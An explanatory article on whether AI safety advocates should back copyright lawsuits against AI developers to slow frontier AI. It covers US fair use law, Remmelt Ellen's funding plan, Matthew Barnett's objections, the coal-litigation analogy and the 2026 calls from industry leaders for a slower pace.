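# Whether AI safety advocates should back copyright litigation to slow frontier AI development

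## The proposal and the law behind it

Since 2022, some of the people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction have discussed slowing its development by helping authors, artists and publishers sue the companies that build it. Generative AI models learn from training data, such as text, images, audio and code, and developers have copied much of it without asking its owners. Rightsholders, the people and companies that own copyrights, have brought more than 50 infringement cases in the United States, as Dorrell reports in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*.

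Under the proposal, AI safety advocates (people and organisations working to reduce the risk of catastrophe or extinction from advanced AI) would put their names, expertise or money behind copyright lawsuits against AI developers. The plaintiffs are suing over consent and payment, but supporters of the proposal hope that developers' losses in court would slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Other advocates expect the plan to fail, to slow the wrong developers or to damage the movement's credibility.

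### Why some people want AI slowed

Advocates of slowing AI argue that developers improve their models faster than researchers learn to make them safe, and much faster than legislatures write rules for them. Delay would give researchers and legislatures time to catch up.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction had spent years trying to design a safe superhuman AI but had hardly considered delaying the dangerous kind. Her definition of slowing included a general slowdown in progress, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work (often called differential technological development), and a halt to particular kinds of system until someone can show that they are safe. She pointed out that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, including human cloning and nuclear energy. She held no firm view on whether to try the same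 with AI, but her first guess was a strong "probably". Copyright suits would mostly produce a general slowdown, since they raise the price of an input that both safe and dangerous projects use.

By 2026 some of the developers' own staff also wanted more time. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, build security measures and strengthen oversight. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", according to Isaac's New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him.

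In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei contrasted the slow pace of regulation with the speed of AI progress. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Four years earlier, he wrote, AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and by 2026 they were doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers.

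Both the July signatories and Amodei want many developers to slow down together, which a lawsuit against one company cannot achieve. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, signed *Pacing the Frontier* with the warning that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Grace collected further objections. Slowing down may let less careful companies or countries take the lead, or may postpone disaster by only a few years. Safety research may also be most useful shortly before dangerous systems arrive, in which case an early delay would help little.

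### From a lawsuit to a lower risk

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For the backing of a copyright suit to lower it, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Support from AI safety advocates leads to more suits, or stronger ones, than rightsholders would bring anyway.
2. The suits end in rulings against developers, or in settlements.
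3. The rulings or settlements make training data costlier or scarcer.
4. Costlier or scarcer data slows progress at the frontier.
5. Slower progress lowers existential risk.

The plan can fail at any step. Large publishers and record labels can already pay for good lawyers, so extra support may change little. The plaintiffs may also lose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that favours broad fair use, thinks the developers have the better legal argument and suspects that many plaintiffs are suing to gain leverage in settlement talks.

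A win doesn't necessarily affect the supply of data either. A court can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, or it can award money. The award can include statutory damages, which don't require the plaintiff to prove any actual loss. The court picks a sum for each infringed work from a range set by law. A developer that pays for past copying may still get new data as cheaply as before. Many developers have also paid for licenses in advance to avoid lawsuits, and *AI Litigation v Licensing* (2025) describes a run of licensing deals with media companies alongside the litigation.

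The best testimony that copyright could slow AI comes from developers and their investors. *Generative AI and Copyright Law* quotes OpenAI telling a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the US Copyright Office that liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of models, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Facilitating Efficient and Effective Copyright Licensing for AI*. Both companies were arguing against liability and had good reason to make it sound ruinous. OpenAI was also describing training without any copyrighted works, but a developer that buys licences can still train on them.

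The last link can even run backwards. If a ruling slowed only the more careful developers, existential risk could go up.

If each link had, say, an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. At 50% a link, that falls to about 3%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is crude because real effects come in degrees. A small chance of success may still justify support that takes little money or effort, but it is a weak case for a larger commitment.

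### Where the copying happens

Copyright gives the owner of a work the sole right to reproduce, distribute, perform, display and adapt it. To establish infringement, a plaintiff must show that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) identifies where such copying occurs in developing an AI model. Courts may consult the Office's analysis but need not follow it.

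Copying begins when developers collect data. They download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter them into subsets. They make new copies at each step, even if they delete the files afterwards. Most of the people and companies who wrote to the Office accepted, or at least did not dispute, that this copying involves the right of reproduction.

Training creates more copies. Engineers load the dataset onto fast storage, and software feeds it to the model in batches. For each batch, the software compares the model's output with the expected output and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. A batch may stay in memory only briefly, and US law counts something as a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". One appeals court found that software in a computer's memory met that test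 because it stayed there long enough for a technician to look at it. Another found that data held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds did not. Whether a batch counts as a copy may matter little, since the developer has already made longer-lasting copies.

It is harder to say whether the finished weights contain copies. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the U.S. Copyright Office that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while the pictures in one of its training sets take up about 80,000. No compression could fit all of those pictures into the model. Yet when researchers typed in the name "Ann Graham Lotz", the model returned a portrait almost identical to one in the training data. The Office concluded that weights can infringe where a model has memorised a substantial part of a work's protected expression. Anyone who later copies those weights may also infringe,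 even if they took no part in the training. This could matter a great deal for models that anyone can download. Users downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than 6 million times in one month.

### Fair use and its four factors

Since developers can seldom deny that they copied, they mostly rely on fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without permission. Congress wrote it into section 107 of the copyright statute, which stands in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2008). The section names criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as typical purposes, then gives courts four factors to weigh:

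1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges also ask whether the use is "transformative", in the sense of adding new meaning or expression. A comedian who borrows a few lines of a song to mock it has a better claim than a company that prints the lyrics on posters.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. The law protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, so a paragraph from a car manual is easier to borrow than a paragraph from a novel.
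3. How much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was. A reviewer who quotes three sentences of a book is on safer ground than a magazine that prints the whole chapter.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value. A school that photocopies a workbook so that its pupils need not buy one takes sales straight from the publisher.

AI developers often copy creative works, usually in full, which counts against them on the second and third fair use factors, but neither factor rules out fair use. Google copied entire books to build a searchable database, and federal appeal judges accepted this as fair use because the database served a different purpose from the books (González Salmerón, 2025, *Can Copyright Survive AI?*).

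Most of the argument concerns purpose and market effect. Developers argue that training changes the purpose of works by turning them into statistical patterns. Rightsholders reply that the resulting models compete with the people whose work was used to train them. Some also argue that AI output can harm a work through market dilution, which means flooding its market with competing works, even if none of them copies it. Ordinary competition is legal, as González Salmerón notes. For example, a novelist may learn from a rival's book and outsell it. Judges have disagreed about whether that comparison holds for a machine that can produce unlimited books.

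Courts have no formula for combining the factors. The House committee that reported on the provision in 1976 wrote that "no generally applicable definition is possible" and left courts to decide each case on its own facts. The Copyright Office did not offer a simple rule for AI either. According to Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025), the Office expected fair use to cover some training, saw a risk of market harm in other cases, and preferred voluntary licensing to new legislation.

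Because of this flexibility, better evidence and better lawyers might change the result of a case, so support from AI safety advocates could help. But a win against one developer may not carry over to another with different data and a different product. Some copyright scholars also dislike using copyright law to serve other causes. González Salmerón quotes Pamela Samuelson of the University of California, Berkeley, who said of suits she thought were meant to destroy the models, "I just don't like copyright law being used for non-copyright purposes."

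### What backing a suit can mean

The easiest way to back the litigation is for an organisation or well-known researcher to endorse the plaintiffs publicly. This risks little beyond the endorser's reputation, but it gives the court nothing to use in deciding the case.

An amicus brief, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case, takes more work and reaches the judges directly. AI safety groups already file them. In July 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, joined 28 scholars and civil society groups in defending a California statute that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. Musk's company xAI was challenging the statute on free speech grounds. The group disclosed in a footnote that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and no outsider had paid for it. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold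 California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports a separate brief on the same side from AI researchers and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence. The case concerns disclosure, not infringement, but advocates could file in a copyright appeal just as openly.

Experts can also help establish the facts. An engineer could test whether a model has memorised a plaintiff's novel, which bears on the legal status of the weights. An economist could estimate how AI output has affected the novel's sales, which bears on the fourth fair use factor.

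Advocates could also recruit plaintiffs. A safety organisation cannot sue over a copyright it does not own, so it would have to find authors or artists who hold valid copyrights, preferably in works that a model demonstrably reproduces.

Litigation funding, which means paying for a lawsuit without being a party to it, is the greatest commitment. In 2022, advocates looked to the investor Peter Thiel's funding of lawsuits against the website Gawker as a precedent. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, expects AI companies to spend tens of millions of dollars on their defence, so a funder would need to be ready for a long and expensive case.

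### Chronology

- October 2022: a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety advocates, asks whether funding artists' lawsuits would help.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 10 December 2022: thehalliard (2022), in *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data?*, puts a related question to the AI Alignment Forum.
- 22 December 2022: Grace publishes her essay on slowing AI.
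- 26 December 2022: Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, argues the other side.
- August 2023: the Copyright Office opens its inquiry into AI.
- September 2023: a plan to assist creators' lawsuits appears on the Effective Altruism Forum.
- 27 December 2023: the New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft.
- 11 February 2025: a judge rules in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.
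- May 2025: the Copyright Office releases its analysis of AI training.
- June 2025: judges rule in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*.
- September 2025: Anthropic agrees to a $1.5 billion settlement with the *Bartz* authors.
- July 2026: AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures by the 28th, when Stan covered it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).
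- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown. Policymakers react in different ways, as White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.
- December 2026: the heads of several leading developers are on record in favour of a slower pace, and AI safety advocates still disagree about the copyright route.

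## The case for backing the lawsuits

The LessWrong user who raised the idea in October 2022 wanted to give safety research more time by making training data scarcer. If courts made developers license their data, the user argued, developers would have far less of it and would build weaker models. Artists who objected to OpenAI's use of their pictures in DALL-E 2, an image generator, could bring the case that set this precedent. Lawsuits in the United States are expensive, but a rich backer, like Thiel in the Gawker case, could raise the artists' chances by paying for better lawyers.

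One reader, who is not a lawyer, replied that US courts would probably see training as transformative, and suggested campaigning for new rules. The proposer answered that the Supreme Court could go either way, which was a reason to spend money on a stronger legal argument. This reasoning is sound, since a backer gains little by funding a suit that is certain to win or lose, but it applies better to a suit by an illustrator than to one by a large publisher, which can pay its own lawyers.

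Another reader thought that developers had trained on pirated books, and argued that downloading a book without paying for it infringes copyright whatever the downloader does with it later. A suit on those grounds could succeed even if training itself is fair use, but a developer could then comply by buying the book.

### Remmelt Ellen's plan

A more detailed plan came in September 2023 from Remmelt Ellen, a research coordinator at AI Safety Camp, which runs projects for people new to the field. Ellen had spent years organising in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety work. He has since left it. He doubts that anyone could control a generally intelligent AI for long, but his case for lawsuits does not depend on this. In an earlier funding request, *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, he argued only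 that safety researchers would need many decades at their current pace, while AI companies were advancing much faster.

Ellen's first step was to enforce existing laws rather than wait a year or two for new AI legislation that might never pass. He believed AI companies had copied so much of the web that they had already broken laws on copyright, privacy and the sharing of child abuse images. He thought the copyright case was stronger in the European Union than in the United States.

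The next step was to fund people who were already organising. Ellen counted more than 25 organisations acting for people whose data AI companies had taken, and he had talked to the leaders of several, including the Authors Guild and the Concept Art Association. Creators had filed six class actions in the United States but were short of money, which AI safety donors could supply.

Ellen also expected lawsuits to divide people less than campaigns about extinction. A judge can decide whether a company harmed the plaintiff without having an opinion on whether AI will end the world. A donor commenting under the name J C found this confusing, since suing a company seems more likely to cause conflict than working with it. Ellen replied that he meant conflict between AI safety advocates and other critics of AI. He hoped money for creators would ease the feud with AI ethics researchers in particular.

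Ellen distrusted the main alternative, risk-based regulation. AI companies help define and measure the risks, so he expected them to end up shaping the rules. His examples included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company's own staff and board judge whether a model is too dangerous. He wrote that a company facing a lawsuit, by contrast, can at most try not to lose.

A commenter disputed this, arguing that regulation could hardly make things worse because there were almost no limits on the size of models in 2023, while losing a lawsuit can set a precedent that helps the other side. The commenter thought the US Federal Trade Commission had weakened its own powers in this way by losing cases against technology companies. Ellen replied that companies expected some regulation, and that weak rules could take the place of strong ones. He accepted the point about precedent.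 He wanted to prepare any European case slowly, because the artists suing over Stable Diffusion had made technical mistakes, such as calling its pictures "mosaics". Companies also have more options in court than Ellen allowed. They can settle, as Anthropic did with the *Bartz* plaintiffs, and a settlement sets no precedent.

Finally, Ellen saw copyright suits as a template for other lawsuits. Once copyright suits had restricted data, workers could sue over their treatment, customers over unsafe products, and environmental groups over pollution from data centres and chip factories. The same commenter thought these suits were poorly suited to preventing extinction, because an AI that runs on nuclear power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal. Ellen agreed about the power supply, but he considered the pollution a serious harm in itself.

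Some of the pollution suits have since been filed. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its data centres. The environmental law group Earthjustice is helping with the case, one of more than 70 data centre matters it has taken on, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution*. The plaintiffs want the court to stop xAI from running turbines without permits and, as Earthjustice explains elsewhere, to make it install the best available pollution controls. The first order could leave xAI short of power for a while, but under the second it could keep training models with cleaner turbines. The suit concerns the air that people near the turbines breathe, and the plaintiffs did not need a copyright precedent to bring it.

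### The search for money

Ellen posted his funding request in 2023 on Manifund, a website where donors discuss and fund projects in public. He asked for $40,000 to cover six months of his own work. If more money came in, he proposed to spend it on one or more of these:

- $40,000 for Tony Trupia, who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer
- $45,000 to prepare a class action by data workers against OpenAI
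- $45,000 to prepare a European copyright case
- $48,000 for two legal experts to spend four weeks comparing legal routes in Europe

The list totals $218,000. Given what AI companies can spend on their defence, that would have paid for little more than preparation, but he thought lawsuits could use millions of dollars later.

J C opposed the grant, partly because Ellen had often attacked effective altruists on Twitter and so seemed poorly suited to delicate political work. J C would rather have paid him to lead a protest march. Kerry Vaughan, another commenter, offered Ellen $500 outside the website, but meant it as support for someone willing to criticise his own funders. Ellen had also applied to the Lightspeed grant programme, and he hoped that wealthy donors would contribute once the legal research, which still needed funding, was finished.

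No public record shows that a funder concerned with existential risk paid for Remmelt Ellen's plan or for any copyright suit against an AI developer, though a private gift could have gone unrecorded. Trupia's suit later stalled, Ellen reported in *Twelve lawsuits against OpenAI*, but he was still inviting people to fund legal action outside the United States. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar appeal on behalf of creators and privacy advocates.

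US rightsholders have kept suing with no known help from AI safety donors, which weakens the argument that they need the money. Ellen's case for funding was stronger in Europe, where he knew of no copyright suit by creators against a major AI company when he wrote his request. A small grant there might have started one that would not otherwise have happened.

### What lawsuits did to coal

Ellen's model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. He wrote that it had sued coal plant after coal plant over any violations it could find, and had stopped the industry from growing under President Trump. The group had used these tactics since well before Trump took office. Bruce Nilles, who ran its coal campaign, wanted to fight new plants "at each and every stage", from zoning to railways. Electricity Forum's *Environmentalists target four-dozen coal plants* describes that effort when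 opponents were contesting at least 48 plants in 29 states.

In 2011 the Sierra Club and Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, launched a campaign called Beyond Coal. By 2019, 289 of the 530 coal units running at its launch had closed (Storrow 2019, *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?*). Researchers disagree about how many of those units would have closed without the campaign.

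Drake and York (2021), in *Kicking Ash*, give the campaign the most credit. They followed American coal units from 2008 to 2016 and estimated how much each kind of pressure had shortened a unit's expected life. Units targeted by Beyond Coal closed 24.4 months earlier on average, the largest effect any factor had on a single unit. Coal units normally run for 50 to 60 years, though, so the campaign cut the targeted units' lives by about 4%. A federal rule on air pollution that crosses state lines took about 21 months off each unit it affected, but it affected far more units. In *What's really driving coal power's demise*, their summary for The Conversation, the researchers concluded that federal policy was more effective.

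Even the two years are not all due to lawsuits. Beyond Coal also lobbied politicians and organised local residents, and Drake and York did not separate the effect of the suits from that of the other work. Bloomberg's foundation had also given the campaign more than $174 million, about 800 times everything on Ellen's list combined.

*The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors* (Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, 2018) reached a very different conclusion. US coal production fell by 37% between 2008 and 2016, and the paper attributed 92% of that fall to natural gas becoming cheaper relative to coal and 6% to environmental regulation. It did not estimate the effect of activism separately, so any effect Beyond Coal had is included in its other categories. Drake and York had found no evidence that low gas prices brought closures forward, although they found that steadier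 gas prices did.

Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Drake and York looked at when units closed, while Coglianese and colleagues looked at how much coal the country produced. A power company can burn much less coal at a plant for years before closing it. The choice of baseline also affects the estimates. Coglianese and colleagues cite a rival estimate that gives cheap gas only 49% of the credit, but it compares coal use with what the government had forecast in 2006, before the recession reduced demand for electricity. None of these figures easily supports the view that lawsuits were the main reason for coal's decline.

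Some evidence suggests that a legal order can work on its own. In 2009 a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, required Duke Energy to close or refuel two units at its Gallagher plant in Indiana. In *Enforcing Clean Air, Achieving Climate Benefits*, Cho, Baker and Manner (2025) compared Indiana's emissions with those of other states and found that the plant's coal use fell sharply from 2011 and that the state's emissions stayed lower afterwards. This evidence comes from one plant, and other changes specific to Indiana could have affected the result.

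Lawyers may also have mattered most where the market was not allowed to work. Leah Stokes, a climate policy researcher whom Storrow interviewed, pointed to Ohio, where regulators tried to protect struggling coal plants and somebody had to argue the other side at the hearings. Another analyst told him that environmentalists were especially good at blocking permits for new plants. Blocking new plants, which none of the studies above measured, is closer to what Ellen had in mind than closing old ones.

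The biggest problem with the comparison is the role of gas. Coal campaigners were pushing power companies towards gas, which was already getting cheaper, and a company that switched cut its carbon emissions. An AI developer that switches from scraped books to licensed ones still ends up with a frontier model. Its investors also want it to grow, whereas many coal plants were losing money.

Even in the coal case, some of the gains were lost. Drake and York estimated that surviving coal units took over 40% of the electricity that the closed ones had produced. Governments can also reverse closures. Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal 2025* (2025) describes federal orders that forced coal plants to stay open, and Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal* reports that in January 2026 the group challenged one that extended the life of a unit in Colorado. The Trump administration has already tried something similar for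 AI. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit against xAI, claiming the power to veto such cases, but the judge refused.

### The neighbours who want to keep their view

Several readers of Ellen's plan objected that copyright suits are not meant to reduce existential risk. A commenter answered them with a different story about a coal plant. In it, an environmental group wants to stop a new plant and discovers that the developer never got proper planning permission. Neighbors are furious, but only because the plant would spoil their view. They would be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere, which would do nothing for the climate.

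The commenter thought the environmentalists would be "insane" not to help the neighbours. The company loses time, money and goodwill to the neighbours' protests and lawsuits, and it may give up altogether because other sites are hard to find. The neighbours do most of the work, some of them may come to care about the climate, and saving the view is a good thing anyway. The commenter argued that protecting creators might likewise slow all AI companies at once, and would be easier to achieve than a complete pause because more people want it.

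This is a good answer to anyone who refuses an ally for having different motives. It supports these particular lawsuits only if the data AI companies need is hard to get. If they can easily buy it, they are like a power company with a second site ready. Ellen said the creators he talked to wanted a right to refuse as well as payment. If enough of them refused, good data would become scarce.

In reply to Barnett's 2022 essay against such alliances, a LessWrong user called scasper argued that strict copyright rules for image generators would slow work that could later feed into riskier systems. The rules would also reduce the revenue of companies working on dangerous AI and set precedents that judges could apply to other kinds of model. In the same discussion, Lauro Langosco thought it clear that strong limits on data would slow AI capabilities, and considered any damage to safety research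 more speculative.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, John Maxwell told Barnett that he would like AI companies to pay a fee to every artist whose work was in their training data and who signed up for one. This would reduce the companies' profits and therefore their incentive to move fast. Minh Nguyen, who had organised climate protests, argued that opposition to AI would grow whether or not safety advocates joined it, and that if they stayed away, other people would decide what it demanded. Both were discussing legislation, but a safety group that paid for a lawsuit would have a similar chance to influence what the plaintiffs asked for.

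### If there is little time left

Barnett allowed one exception to his argument. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, he wrote, safety advocates might have little choice but to help friendly groups pass badly designed rules, which would be "desperate, but sensible". He was somewhat more optimistic about the timing, and thought that with more than five years there would be better chances to regulate AI openly because of extinction risk.

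Barnett's five-year period ends in December 2027, and AI's progress in programming has made a short timeline harder to dismiss than it was in 2022. But in making his exception, Barnett also assumed that advocates had few other options. An advocate who expects a short timeline might now do better to work with the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* and the chief executives who want a slower pace.

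Short timelines are also a problem for the lawsuits. One commenter on Ellen's plan offered to contribute if any of the cases was likely to finish within six to twelve months. The commenter expected OpenAI to keep appealing until it was too late, and preferred to campaign for a global moratorium. Ellen replied that a moratorium would take even longer. He said the effort to get a nuclear non-proliferation treaty lasted from 1946 to 1968, whereas lawsuits use existing courts, involve only a few parties each and can run at the same time.

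Ellen may well be right about treaties, but a suit still has to succeed, survive appeals and change what developers do before powerful AI arrives. At the Gallagher plant, coal use began to fall sharply two years after the decree, when the legal dispute was already over. Someone who expects powerful AI within three years should therefore prefer to back a case already close to judgment, but most of those cases have managed without AI safety money. A new European suit of the kind Ellen wanted would have needed the money more but taken longer to reach a result.

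## The case against backing the lawsuits

In December 2022, digital artists staged a mass protest against AI art on ArtStation, a website where they show their work. Some people were planning to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law. Barnett called this movement "neo-luddite", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He sympathised with artists who would lose income, but he thought nearly free, personalised entertainment was too valuable to give up. He addressed his essay to friends who agreed but still wanted to help the artists because doing so might slow AI.

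### Barnett's argument

Barnett accepted that delay would be good, other things being equal. His case against getting it this way has five premises:

1. AI progress depends on several inputs, mainly computing power, data and better algorithms. If a law restricts one of them, developers carry on with the others.
2. The restriction affects what kind of AI they build, and some kinds are easier than others to align, which means giving them goals that suit people.
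3. Artists choose restrictions for their own ends. Only by coincidence would these slow the parts of AI development that could cause extinction.
4. A country that adopts poor rules may find it very hard to switch to better ones.
5. If very powerful AI is more than five years away, there will be other chances to regulate it openly because of extinction risk.

He concluded that safety advocates should hold out for rules aimed at the real danger. As an example of a bad rule, he imagined Congress limiting commercial developers to very permissively licensed training data, such as public domain works. Talking to their models might feel like talking to someone from over 95 years ago, and researchers might lose data they needed for alignment. He also mentioned, as a secondary reason, the danger of an overhang, a stock of unused inputs that allows a sudden jump when a restriction ends.

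Barnett objected to promoting the artists' own policies just because they were "better than nothing", and thought doing so might also be mildly dishonest. He did not object to people who want AI delayed and say that their reasons differ from the artists'. A commenter, Davidmanheim, complained that this position was too abstract to guide any real decision. Barnett replied that, for example, he would not fund the artists' lobbying group. Davidmanheim agreed that donating to it would be ineffective.

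Barnett was writing about legislation, and his argument only partly fits lawsuits. Plaintiffs do choose their demands for their own ends, but bad court outcomes are often easier to escape than bad statutes, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges and a settlement binds only those who sign it. A Supreme Court decision would be much harder to undo. Even without such a decision, licensing could become permanent. Publishers would earn money from it, and EFF expects the largest technology companies to use expensive licences to keep smaller rivals out. Both groups would then have a reason to oppose any replacement.

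### Can cooperation stay limited?

The LessWrong user scasper accused Barnett of attacking a position nobody held, since people had suggested working with artists for specific purposes rather than adopting their whole agenda. Lauro Langosco agreed with Barnett that adopting whatever other groups proposed would be bad, but thought a successful alliance would find the common interests and push only for those.

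This criticism doesn't refute Barnett's example, because someone who pays for a lobbyist pays for everything the lobbyist asks for. Similarly, someone who funds a lawsuit can't pay for half a complaint, and the plaintiffs decide whether to settle. Advocates can limit their cooperation more easily when they contribute their own work. They can use an amicus brief to support one of the plaintiffs' arguments and reject another. An engineer can test whether a model has memorised a novel without having an opinion on what the court should do about it. So scasper's reply is a good defence of briefs and expert evidence, but not of litigation funding.

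Another commenter, Jsevillamol, went through the artists' likely demands. Labels on AI content seemed slightly good for safety, but Jsevillamol was unsure about requiring developers to train only on works whose owners had opted in. In 2022 hardly anyone sold curated training data, because copyright in it was hard to enforce. Stronger copyright might make the business profitable and so give developers more and better data. According to EFF, the market in licences for training data was worth $2.5 billion by February 2025. That makes Jsevillamol's worry more plausible, although the deals EFF mentions are for material that already existed, such as Reddit posts and Wall Street Journal articles.

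A commenter called c.trout found the public-domain scenario far-fetched. The visual artists c.trout had heard from wanted to be asked or paid, and c.trout knew of nobody who wanted to ban the scraping of ordinary web text. If c.trout is right, Barnett's worst case is unlikely, but so is much of the slowdown that supporters of the lawsuits hope for.

### If restrictions are coming anyway

Minh Nguyen, the climate organiser who expected opposition to AI to grow with or without safety advocates, also suggested that advocates find a good policy, explain to artists' groups how it would solve their problem, and see who agrees. If half the groups refused, advocates could work with the other half. Nguyen thought Barnett had assumed these groups would be unreasonable before anyone had asked them.

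A commenter on Barnett's essay was more pessimistic, arguing that safety advocates would never get to pick the rules. At best they would have some say alongside many groups with other aims. The commenter concluded that they should endorse any rules that are better than none, after allowing for the risk of getting stuck with them.

These replies expose a weakness in Barnett's advice, because the well-designed rule he wanted to wait for may never arrive. But they work better for legislation than for lawsuits, since advocates can draft a bill and take it to artists' groups, while a judge decides the dispute that the parties bring. The claim that restrictions are coming anyway also weakens the case for spending money on them. If courts will issue major rulings regardless, an advocate might gain something by filing a brief on how they should rule, but would gain little by paying for one more plaintiff.

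### The five-year exception in December 2026

The five years in Barnett's exception end in December 2027 if counted from his essay, but his reasoning doesn't depend on when he wrote it. Someone applying it in December 2026 should ask whether very powerful AI will arrive before the end of 2031.

Many more people would now say that the five-year condition holds than at the start of the year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that he was finishing research on why people expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than before when opinion swung toward earlier dates. One of his examples is the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 had dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Wiblin still gives four reasons why AGI could take a long time, so the question remains open, but an advocate can reasonably believe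 that the condition holds.

The exception also depended on advocates lacking better options, which is harder to judge. Barnett had predicted that people would take the risk of extinction more seriously as AI improved. Employees and chief executives have since called for a slower pace, which partly supports his prediction, but their statements aren't binding. If the statements have no effect, advocates will be close to the desperate position that Barnett described.

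Lawsuits are a poor fallback for advocates who want to try the open route first, because they take years to produce a result. Advocates would have to start them before knowing whether they were needed. An advocate who takes the exception seriously should therefore decide now whether to back litigation.

Barnett's views have changed since 2022. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and he now argues for faster AI development because he expects medical breakthroughs to save billions of lives. His earlier argument is based on the premise that delay is worthwhile, so people who still believe that can use it whatever he thinks now.

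### Asking for a ban openly

In *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, a LessWrong discussion from October 2022, one reader rejected the idea of funding artists' lawsuits on principle. The reader wrote that anyone who wants to ban these models should "push for that directly", and that banning them indirectly is "evil". Readers then argued about whether the use of pirated books already made the models illegal. One participant thought that the piracy and the model were separate matters, and that demanding a licence for each book made as much sense as telling someone who robs a Starbucks to buy a pastry first.

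There are at least two good reasons to dislike indirect bans. A copyright ruling that happened to stop frontier AI would do so without anyone having debated whether frontier AI should be stopped. And a court that stretches a law to cover AI developers may make it cover other people too.

Still, people often enforce one law for the sake of something else. American prosecutors convicted the gangster Al Capone of tax evasion, and few people think this was unfair, because he had not paid his taxes. Similarly, an advocate who supports authors suing over pirated books is asking the court to apply a law that the developer may well have broken. Backing market dilution claims is harder to defend on these grounds, because they depend on courts accepting a disputed theory. An advocate who thinks the theory is wrong but argues for it anyway to slow AI has no good answer to the objection.

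Advocates would answer the charge of dishonesty by stating in their briefs that they fear extinction. But a judge could do little with that, since extinction is not one of the four fair use factors, and the advocates would still need a sincere argument about copyright.

Some critics of large technology companies have welcomed copyright suits as a way to weaken monopolies. An article in Lawfare argues that focusing on authors' rights alone is ineffective for this, because the biggest copyright owners are very large themselves. Safety advocates don't mind how large the plaintiff is, but they too are relying on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

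Some people who worry about extinction from AI judge copyright policy on its own merits. In *Copyright Confrontation #1*, Mowshowitz (2024) asked what rule would be fair in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI. He expected that requiring permission would raise costs and make models worse, and he counted this as a drawback to weigh against the fact that most creators otherwise get nothing. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of this risk, who found copyright law too "insane" to care about the legal merits of either side. Yudkowsky would prefer compulsory licences, which let anyone build on a work for a fee set by law. Such licences would take away creators' power to refuse, which Remmelt Ellen's hope of making data scarce depends on.

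### Search engines, scholars and libraries

EFF fears that wider copyright would damage useful kinds of copying that most people never notice, a concern unrelated to extinction. For example, a search engine has to copy pages before it can index them. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supports Anthropic against a group of music publishers led by Concord, lists appeal court decisions that accepted copying for image search, book search and plagiarism detection. If courts narrowed fair use to restrict AI training, these services might lose some of their legal protection.

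EFF saw signs of this in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where the judge ruled against a start-up whose software helped lawyers find court opinions. Ross had asked for a licence to train on Thomson Reuters's summaries of the opinions. Thomson Reuters refused and sued, and the case put Ross out of business. The suit did stop an AI developer, but that developer made a legal search tool rather than frontier AI.

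Researchers also rely on fair use for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in more material than anyone could read. EFF cites evidence that such research is more common in countries where the law protects it. A white paper hosted by MIT (2026) describes tools that learn to extract information from scientific papers, and a model that could check news items for accuracy and bias. EFF's example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is weaker because Google DeepMind trained it mainly on a database of protein structures that anyone may use.

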